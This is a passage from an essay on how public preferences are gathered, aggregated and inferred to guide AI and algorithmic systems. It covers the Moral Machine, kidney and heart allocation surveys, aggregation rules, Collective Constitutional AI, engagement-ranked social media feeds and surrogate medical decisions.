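averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. This corresponds to sparing the young in roughly three-quarters of the choices between the two. The other strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Players also tended, less strongly, to spare law-abiding pedestrians, women, fit people and people of high social status.

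The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their pattern of answers. The Western group covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a stronger preference for sparing women. If cars followed local opinion, a car would give more weight to a pedestrian's age and sex after crossing from Germany into France.

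Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already proposed a rule in 2017 that prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues point out that the ban clashes with the strong preference for sparing children. They do not conclude that the commission was wrong, but they warn that officials who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child in such a dilemma.

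People may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the road, if they find the rules repugnant. That is a good practical reason to find out what the public thinks, but a weaker reason to adopt its preferences. The players who favoured children also favoured executives over homeless people, and few governments would want to put that into law. Somebody has to decide which preferences should become rules, and data on those preferences are not enough to decide it because, as critics of Delphi pointed out, what people think is right may not be what is right.

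Some of the preferences may also reflect injustice. In countries with greater economic inequality, players treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may affect people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both the inequality and the preferences. Either way, a rule based on local answers would give poor pedestrians the least protection in some of the most unequal countries.

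The conflict with the German rule may come partly from the game, which gave players no way to say that a trait should not count. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, and people largely preferred it. The game's players were self-selected, and some countries had barely 100 of them. The game also assumed that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die, which no real car does.

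### Priorities for kidneys

Research on kidney exchange has gone further towards an actual rule. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and software chooses the swaps. Sometimes several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's priorities to break such ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

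The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics of a patient should count and which should not. Eighty said age should count, although the instructions had used age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came second and general health third. The researchers then asked 289 other people to choose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had been light or heavy drinkers before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs, which people took seven minutes on average to judge.

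A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the choices into a score p for each patient, so that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young, healthy light drinker scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the elderly heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. According to the model, people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236).

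The scores measure how often people choose one patient over another. Nearly everyone may agree on a choice while thinking the difference is slight, so Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that the public considers saving the first patient four times as important as saving the second. The researchers also never asked respondents whether one favoured patient should come before two others, so they used the scores only when the number of transplants was the same either way.

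The scores had a large effect even though the software used them only to break ties. In simulations covering five years, about 62% of patients in every group found a match when the software ignored the scores. When it used them, the most favoured group found matches nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The change mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Nearly equal scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, produced almost the same result, so the order of the groups mattered much more than the size of the scores. Judgments that other people made in seven minutes could determine whether an elderly heavy drinker with blood type O gets a kidney.

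Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in practice. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and would want patients, donors and medical staff to contribute to a real policy. But Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that decision-makers have already used comparisons of this kind to develop the scoring system that the United States recently introduced for lungs and is considering for hearts.

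Zilberstein and colleagues think such surveys should ask people to choose the ends rather than the means. In their own survey, each participant answered about 40 questions comparing the results of whole policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant and fairness. The researchers combined the answers into a single set of weights and had a computer search for the policy that scored best. Current US policy for hearts achieved 66% of the best score possible with perfect hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%.

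This approach has a clear advantage, since someone may have a considered view on whether to accept more deaths on the waiting list in return for better survival after a transplant, without knowing how many points a patient should get for being on a heart pump. But the 95% measures only how well the policy achieves the aims as weighted, not whether the weights are right. The score is also a weighted sum, so a big enough gain on one aim can make up for any loss on another. Participants therefore cannot express the view that no group's chances should fall below a certain level, whatever the benefit to others.

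Zilberstein and colleagues have reasons for keeping the formula simple. They proved that finding the best outcome for arbitrary preferences can require exponentially more information as the number of aims grows. They also gave language models the participants' written explanations, but none of the models predicted people's choices better than the weighted sum did.

Using a language model instead of the public would hide much of the disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices between kidney patients with those of models released in 2024 and 2025. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could, although people often did. Training one model on 3,960 human decisions raised its accuracy in predicting people's choices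 from 58% to 77%. Trained models also chose the coin more often, but mostly in cases where people had chosen one of the patients.

### Asking the same person again

Researchers who ask each survey question only once assume that people would give the same answer tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated some pairs in every session, changing the order of the patients and their characteristics.

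When one patient was clearly the better choice, people almost always repeated their answer. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. People were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Answers changed most when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, as one would expect if the person found the decision difficult.

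The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, because models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time. Even so, a person's answers last week may be only a slightly better guide to their answers today than a stranger's answers.

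*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. For the people whose answers were least stable, the error rate of models trained on individuals was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group, and in most of the tests it rose further over time.

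Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person gives two different ones. That depends on why the answer changed. Some participants gradually relied on fewer characteristics, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. The earlier answers are probably better evidence if they were tired, and the later ones if they had been thinking. The choices look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask for reasons, as Liscio and colleagues did in the Dutch energy consultation. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) takes this approach, using interviews with 20 members of the public about how such decisions ought to be made.

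Unstable answers are a smaller problem for a majority vote than for a record of one person's values. Suppose 60% of people usually favour patient A and 40% favour patient B, and everyone has a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer when surveyed. The survey would then show a smaller majority for A, 57.2%, since 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572. This holds only if people switch at random. If fatigue makes everyone decide by age, for example, a larger sample will not correct the error.

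### Median, mean and midpoint

Researchers then need a way to combine people's answers. Suppose five people are asked how much weight a policy should give to a value, such as priority for patients who have waited a long time, and they answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 8. The median, or middle answer, is 3, the mean is 3.6, and the midpoint between the two extremes is 5.

The table compares the results by how far they are from what people wanted. The last column gives the result if the fifth person exaggerates and answers 10.

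| Rule | Result | Total distance from the five answers | Distance from the least satisfied person | Result if 8 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 13 | 3 | 6 |

The median keeps the total distance as small as possible. Liscio and colleagues call a rule of this kind utilitarian because it stays close to the majority. The two people who answered 3 get exactly what they want. The fifth person's answer counts only as more than 3, so an answer of 4 would have had the same influence.

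The midpoint is egalitarian in the sense that it makes the least satisfied person as well off as possible. Compared with the median, it is closer to what the fifth person wanted and further from what each of the other four wanted. Such a rule can protect a minority from being ignored, but it protects whoever is furthest from the rest, whether that is a patient with an unusual need or a fanatic.

The mean lies between the two because it lets strength of feeling count. Each extra point a person gives the value raises the result by a fifth of a point, whoever that person is. This seems fair if an 8 from one person means the same as an 8 from another, but the mean will favour people who just use bigger numbers. Utilitarians who care about total benefit might still prefer the mean to the median when the numbers measure how much each person stands to gain.

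The rules also differ in how much a person can gain by answering dishonestly. The fifth person could get the full 8 by answering 14 under the midpoint or 30 under the mean, but no exaggeration would help under the median. Limiting the scale to 10 reduces the damage but still leaves an incentive to exaggerate. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false answer can significantly change an egalitarian result.

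There is good reason to expect such behaviour in organ allocation. In 2018, US policy began to give relatively high priority to heart patients on a certain type of balloon pump. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of patients with the pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some doctors may have had sound medical reasons, but Anagnostides and colleagues see considerable evidence of gaming. Hospitals that adapt treatment to the rules could well adapt their survey answers too, if those answers determined the next set of rules.

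The rule that is hardest to manipulate therefore does the least for an unusual minority. A public body that expects lobbying could reasonably choose the median and protect minorities separately, for example by guaranteeing every group a minimum chance of a transplant. That too would be an ethical choice, which the body would have to defend.

### A weighted average of humanity

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed combining moral views on a much larger scale. He said in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune in October. The remark was evidently loose, but it raises the same questions as the five answers. Someone would have to choose the weights, and weighting all human beings equally would give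 India and China together more than a third of the total. The average may also be a position that nobody holds, like the mean of 3.6.

In the same report, the anthropologist Webb Keane of the University of Michigan raises a more basic objection to AI companies consulting religious leaders to collect moral ideas for their models. He argues that this treats religion as a rule book, which fits the scriptural religions, above all the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). For many believers, morality is bound up with ritual, relationships and the often untidy ways people live. If a company extracts principles from all traditions and averages them, it will give the most influence to those that are easiest to write down and may distort the others.

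Keane's objection does not rule out every kind of aggregation. A question about how long a patient has waited means much the same to a Buddhist and a Baptist, so it makes sense to compare their answers. It is much less clear what it would mean to average their views on how to honour the dead.

### Fair principles and true ones

Even a perfect method of aggregation would leave the question of why the fifth person should accept the result. One possible answer is that the result is morally correct. Iason Gabriel argues that designers of AI should not rely on this answer. His case, which Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases largely on Rawls, runs roughly as follows:

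1. No moral theory that anyone can now point to is likely to contain the whole truth, since each has implications that are very hard to accept or leaves too much undecided.
2. Even if somebody found the true theory, reasonable people would go on disagreeing, and evidence and argument alone would not persuade them all.
3. Building powerful AI on that theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which could lead to a form of domination.
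4. Designers should instead look for principles that people could accept as free and equal persons, even if they accept them for different reasons.

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to build on what people around the world already agree on, such as basic human rights. Another is to combine individual views through a fair procedure, as in the example of the five answers. The third is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society.

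The veil of ignorance gives fairly clear guidance on some of the preferences recorded by the Moral Machine. People who did not know whether they were executives or homeless would have no reason to let cars spare executives first. They would want cars to save more lives, because that would improve everyone's chances. The guidance on age is less clear. A rule that favours the young could benefit almost everybody at some point, since old people were once young, and it might lengthen the average life. But people behind the veil would also have to consider what it is like to be old in a society whose machines treat their lives as less worth saving. Reasonable people could disagree about this, so the German commission's ban is defensible but not the only fair rule.

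Fairness is itself a moral idea, so someone who rejects the equality of persons will see Gabriel's principles as one more imposition. This is not a serious defect, because no method of choosing rules could be neutral between those who think everyone's interests count and those who don't. Gabriel also needs people to agree only on how to govern a particular technology, which is much less than agreeing on a whole moral theory.

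A bigger difficulty is that the agreement behind the veil is imaginary. A dissenting patient never took part in it, and philosophers disagree about what people behind the veil would choose. Gabriel also wants principles that real people endorse on reflection, and we can only find out whether they do by asking them.

### What the dissenter has reason to accept

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourced moral judgments, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement. A person who disagrees with a controversial decision could still have epistemic reasons to accept it, meaning grounds for thinking that it is probably right, or political reasons, such as those that lead a voter on the losing side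 to accept a law. Schuster and Kilov conclude that the three methods fail because they provide neither kind of reason.

The kidney studies support the epistemic half of the argument. When 99% of people choose the same patient, their agreement is some evidence that the choice is right. In controversial cases, people disagree with one another and individuals give inconsistent answers, so a narrow majority is poor evidence.

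A losing voter usually has an equal vote, a public debate, courts that protect certain rights and another election in a few years. The elderly heavy drinker in the kidney exchange had none of these. Strangers ranked him in an online survey, and he had no chance to answer them.

Some defenders of public participation accept this as a criticism of inference but think deliberation and consent can supply what is missing. Collective Constitutional AI, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, is a useful test. In 2023 the two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

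The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support, and reworded them as instructions for training a model. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on the company's rules, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

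This improved on inferring values from behaviour. Participants answered a question about how a chatbot should behave, so nobody had to guess whether a purchase or a move in a game expressed a value. The result was also a list of rules in plain English, which anyone can read and criticise.

The project involved little deliberation, however. Participants could vote on one another's statements but not reply to them, so nobody had to answer an objection. Consent was also limited. There was no vote on the final list, so taking part did not mean approving it, and people outside the United States had no say at all. Anthropic could use as much or as little of the list as it liked. It later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

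Some participants wanted the chatbot to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted individual liberty to come before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the different groups of voters, so the organisers left both out. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it means that the list gives least guidance on the controversial questions that concern Schuster and Kilov. The model still has to respond when a user asks about one of these, and the consultation gives someone who disagrees with the response no reason to accept it.

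More discussion would probably help. It might correct factual mistakes, and people who have heard the other side may find a decision easier to accept. But it would not make everyone agree, and the participants' consent would not bind anyone else. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never agreed to the rules it follows, and a patient who needs a kidney can hardly opt out of the system that allocates kidneys.

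Public institutions can supply the missing authority for rules about crashes and organs. A legislature or a regulator could use surveys like these as evidence, publish its reasons for following or rejecting the majority, and let people challenge the rule in court and change it later. The elderly heavy drinker might still think the rule wrong, but he would know who made it and why, and would have the same right as anyone else to try to change it.

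## Social media feeds ranked by what people click

The Moral Machine and the kidney surveys asked people what they would choose, whereas social media companies mostly watch what people do. When someone opens X, Facebook or TikTok, software picks a few posts from a vast supply, based largely on that person's past clicks, replies and viewing time. Each user gets a separate ranking, so the majority's preferences don't override anyone else's. But people may not endorse the values that their clicks suggest.

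### From clicks to a score

Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and each reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The software removes clearly illegal material, selects a set of candidates and ranks them. In April 2023, a few months before Twitter became X, its ranking rested on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. These included reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The software combined the predictions into a score:

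score = Σ wₖ·pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will respond in way k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives to that response.

The weights Twitter published that year included 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. These add 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.17, to the photo's score. If she has a 2% chance of liking an insult to her political party and a 3% chance of replying to it, the insult gets about 0.42. The insult ranks higher, even though her reply would probably be an angry one.

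The assumption behind such scores comes from economics, where researchers infer what people prefer from what they choose ("revealed preferences"). Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that research on recommendation software often presumes that users find the items they are most likely to engage with the most rewarding. Economists have reasons to trust choices over what people say they want ("stated preferences"). Survey answers may fail to predict behaviour, and respondents may say what they think researchers hope to hear. Clicks are also plentiful and require no extra effort from the user.

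### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested the assumption in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users read all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported the tweet's leaning, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

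The chronological timeline was a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any system, so the difference between the two timelines shows what the algorithm added. The table gives this difference in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
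| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and they made readers think worse of their political opponents (−0.17). But readers also felt slightly happier (0.12).

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, which suggests that clicks are some evidence of what users want. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses what they see.

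Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to draw on, half of them chosen for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostility fell sharply and the timeline did not become more one-sided.

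A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 with their general values. The researchers used a language model to identify which values from Schwartz's theory (19 in its current version) each post expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and of −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

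These correlations are modest, but they show that some kinds of behaviour match people's values better than others. Following, liking and reposting matched them fairly well. Replying matched them poorly, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. The evidence on replies is thin because they made up only 6.8% of recorded responses. If it holds up, a company could learn more about its users' values without asking them, by changing how much weight it gives each kind of behaviour.

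### Feeds ranked by named values

In summer 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants who saw fewer such posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more became 2.48 degrees cooler. Neither change had a measurable effect on time spent or posts shared.

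In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, participants saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or one that added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

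The researchers chose the values in both experiments. Users did not ask for such a ranking and, in the second experiment, liked the result slightly less, so the case for it rests on its benefits to society. That may be a good case, but the participants had consented to an experiment. A platform that ranked everyone's feed this way would need to justify it as a public rule.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) let users choose how much each of the 19 values counted in their feed, using sliders from −1 to 1. A language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the software multiplied the scores by the slider settings and added them up. A post that scored 6 on caring would gain 6 points for a user who set that slider to 1 and lose 6 for one who set it to −1. When 250 people compared their re-ranked feed with the original,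 they correctly told them apart 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

For the users who could adjust every slider, the new order of posts had almost no correlation with the original (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. This is weak evidence, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. The experiment does show that people can steer a feed by values and recognise the result, but not whether they would be glad of it after a month.

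### Impulse and reflection

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan make a mathematical argument against ranking by clicks. They imagine a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2), and the impulsive side can keep the user watching after the reflective side would rather stop.

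In a simplified example, a woman opens a video app that has five videos worth seeing today. Each is worth 3 to her reflective side and takes up time worth 1, so she gains 2 per video, or 10 in total. Every further video is worth nothing but still takes up time worth 1. After the fifth video and each later one, she impulsively watches another with probability p, so on average she watches p/(1 − p) videos too many.

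| p | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

As the app becomes more gripping, viewing rises and her benefit falls. In the last row, she would be better off deleting the app. If she does, her viewing drops to zero without a gradual decline to warn the company. Someone who watched 14 good videos and then stopped would get a benefit of 28. Even a well-meaning company can't tell that person from the woman in the third row, who also watched 14, if it counts only videos. This is an example of the ambiguity between wants and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

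According to Kleinberg and his co-authors, engagement is a good guide when the videos that hold people's attention are also the ones they value, which depends on what the platform offers.

The example assumes that the reflective side is right about what benefits her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to side with it in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he follows his strongest desire but, in an important sense, acts against his own will. The behaviour of another addict, who is happy with his craving, may look the same.

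Two people may both scroll through celebrity gossip until two in the morning, even though only one of them endorses that interest. A ranking based on viewing time will give both of them more gossip.

Critics of Frankfurt, notably Gary Watson, have asked why a desire should gain authority just by being about another desire. A teenager from a strict religious family may linger over posts about gay couples and wish he didn't want to. If shame produced that wish, a feed that hid those posts to satisfy it would not help him. As with adaptive preferences, a second-order desire deserves less weight when fear or a lack of options has shaped it.

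Reflection does not reliably make people more open-minded. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences showed them less. Their own audit found the opposite pattern for political groups, which suggests that some partisanship is deliberate.

### In defence of clicks

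When people say what they want, they may be describing the person they would like to be. In 2009, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman reported that customers of an Australian DVD rental service kept documentaries longer than action films. They had chosen the documentaries expecting to have more serious tastes later. People also like to give respectable answers, so few would tell a researcher that they enjoy watching strangers humiliate each other.

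One small field study offers some evidence that stated preferences can be sincere. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, had 15 people use YouTube Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Everyone could write down what they wanted to see more or less of. For eight of them, the software also asked occasional questions while they watched and kept adjusting the feed. Videos they had asked for made up 49% of this group's feed and 59% of their viewing time, so people watched what they had said they wanted. For the other seven, the figures were 20% and 21%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. However, most requests were for topics such as the Beatles or the Champions League, and people are less tempted to pose when naming such topics than when answering questions about their values.

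Defenders of ranking by clicks also object that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. An adult is entitled to spend the evening watching cat videos, and a company that claims to know her deeper preferences may be imposing its own taste. The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues argue that behavioural economists often assume people have a rational inner self with consistent preferences, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in one. The video app example also assumes something like this inner self.

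The charge of paternalism is convincing when a company overrides a deliberate choice, such as searching for a video or following an account. It is much weaker when someone has only lingered on a post, because a person who pauses over a car crash has not asked to see more of them. No ranking is neutral, since even a chronological feed favours people who post often. If a user asks to see less gossip, a company that keeps showing it because she still clicks on it is overriding her choice.

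However, few people make such requests unprompted. The seven participants without reminders refined their preferences only once between them, and one forgot that the software existed. Many people also find it hard to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants significantly preferred feeds built from a guided interview to feeds built from their own descriptions. An interviewer can help people discover what they want, but can also suggest preferences they didn't already have.

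### When the feed changes the person

Ranking by clicks raises the same problem on a much larger scale. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler et al., 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect.

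A likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, many of them belonging to conservative activists, and they kept following them. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. The two groups of users had originally chosen different feeds, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Some participants may simply have come across arguments they found persuasive, which is not a harm in itself.

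Still, the result makes it less reliable to check an inference against what a user does later. If a company predicts that a user likes political activists, shows her activists for seven weeks and then finds that she follows several, the prediction will look correct, but showing her the activists may have made it true. Even the chronological timeline in the Twitter audit only partly reflects people's own choices, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because years of recommendations had influenced whom they followed.

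A feed can also appear to confirm a wrong inference about people's values without changing those values. Epstein and colleagues suspect that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, that X's algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts, and that this provokes more replies. They have not tested whether this loop exists.

Micah Carroll and colleagues set out a formal treatment of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual mathematics gives a person one fixed reward function, R(s,a), for the value of action a in situation s. Carroll and colleagues write R_θ(s,a), where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The system's action affects both the next situation and the next preferences, with probability

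T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

To decide which action is best, the designer must choose which θ to score the actions with. Suppose a reader values a week of thoughtful essays at 6 and a week of outrage at 2. After one week of outrage, she values each further week of outrage at 9. If she sees only essays, her preferences don't change. The table shows the totals for ten weeks.

| Whose preferences count | Ten weeks of essays | Ten weeks of outrage |
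|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Hers at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Hers in each week | 60 | 83 |

A system that satisfies her preferences week by week will therefore do better by changing them, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate her. Scoring everything by her original preferences would prevent this. But suppose the choice is between pop music and jazz, with the same numbers, and she finds jazz dull at first but comes to love it. Scoring by her original preferences would keep her from something she would be glad to have discovered.

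Other rules have similar problems. A system that plans only one week ahead would avoid outrage, because 2 is less than 6, but it would avoid jazz for the same reason. A rule that requires every version of her to approve would also exclude both. One could ask how her preferences would have developed without the system, but friends, advertisers and other apps would have influenced her too, and it's unclear which of these influences the comparison should include. Carroll and colleagues examined eight definitions of alignment and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

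Ranking by clicks treats a user's growing interest in outrage the same as a growing interest in jazz if both produce the same clicks. People distinguish the two by asking how the change came about, whether the user knew it was happening and whether she has good reason to welcome it. A designer could add measures of these things, but choosing them would require an ethical judgment about which changes in a person are improvements.

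### Preferences and the reasons for them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues trace such difficulties to the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons. The reader works out how to rank essays and outrage rather than consulting a fixed ranking, perhaps drawing on her wish to stay informed, her enjoyment of a good fight and her dislike of who she becomes during one. These values may have no common measure, as Berlin argued about liberty and equality.

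This is a better way to think about the jazz example, though not a formula. Someone who has come to love jazz can usually say what she now hears in it. If the reader's only explanation for her taste for outrage is that she saw so much of it, she has grounds to distrust the change. People often invent reasons afterwards, so reasons are fallible evidence too, but unlike viewing times, they can be discussed and corrected.

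A feed based on this view would need information, at least occasionally, about why people watch what they watch. It would also have to accept conditional instructions. A user may want posts from political opponents when they explain a policy but not when they insult her, and she cannot express this with the 19 sliders.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by all stakeholders. A feed's role is perhaps closest to that of a librarian, who may remember what a reader borrows but does not press betting guides on someone trying to give up gambling. Standards for a feed might forbid a company to exploit habits that users have asked for help resisting, and require it to disclose any attempt to change users' political attitudes. The negotiations would have to include both the targets of hostile posts and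 the people who enjoy reading them. Such negotiations would give a platform a more legitimate basis for the kind of re-ranking that Stray and colleagues tested.

Companies that sell advertising have an obvious reason to resist such standards, though the standards may conflict with their business less than it seems. Milli and colleagues report that some platforms kept more of their users after adding survey answers to their rankings, and the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues had little or no effect on the time people spent on the platforms. But those experiments largely used posts that the platforms' own algorithms had already selected, so companies could lose more if they gave up engagement as the main criterion.

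## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have wanted

Unlike a social media user, who can change the settings or delete the app if she dislikes her feed, a patient in a coma can't object to what others infer about her, and the decision may be whether to restart her heart. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key decision when doctors need it. Relatives usually have to work out what the patient would have wanted. They are often wrong, and some ethicists hope software could do better.

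### Substituted judgment

In many countries, a person who decides for an incapacitated patient, called a surrogate, is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would want something else for herself or thinks another choice would be better for the patient. This standard is known as substituted judgment. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) divide it into the factual question of what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

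Doctors and surrogates usually follow three standards in order. They first follow any instructions the patient gave in conversation or in a written advance directive. If she left none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which relies on her values, past choices and remarks. If these are unknown, the decision depends on what would benefit her most. Few people write directives, and Funer and Hempeler note that existing ones are often too vague for the decision at hand, so surrogates frequently have to guess.

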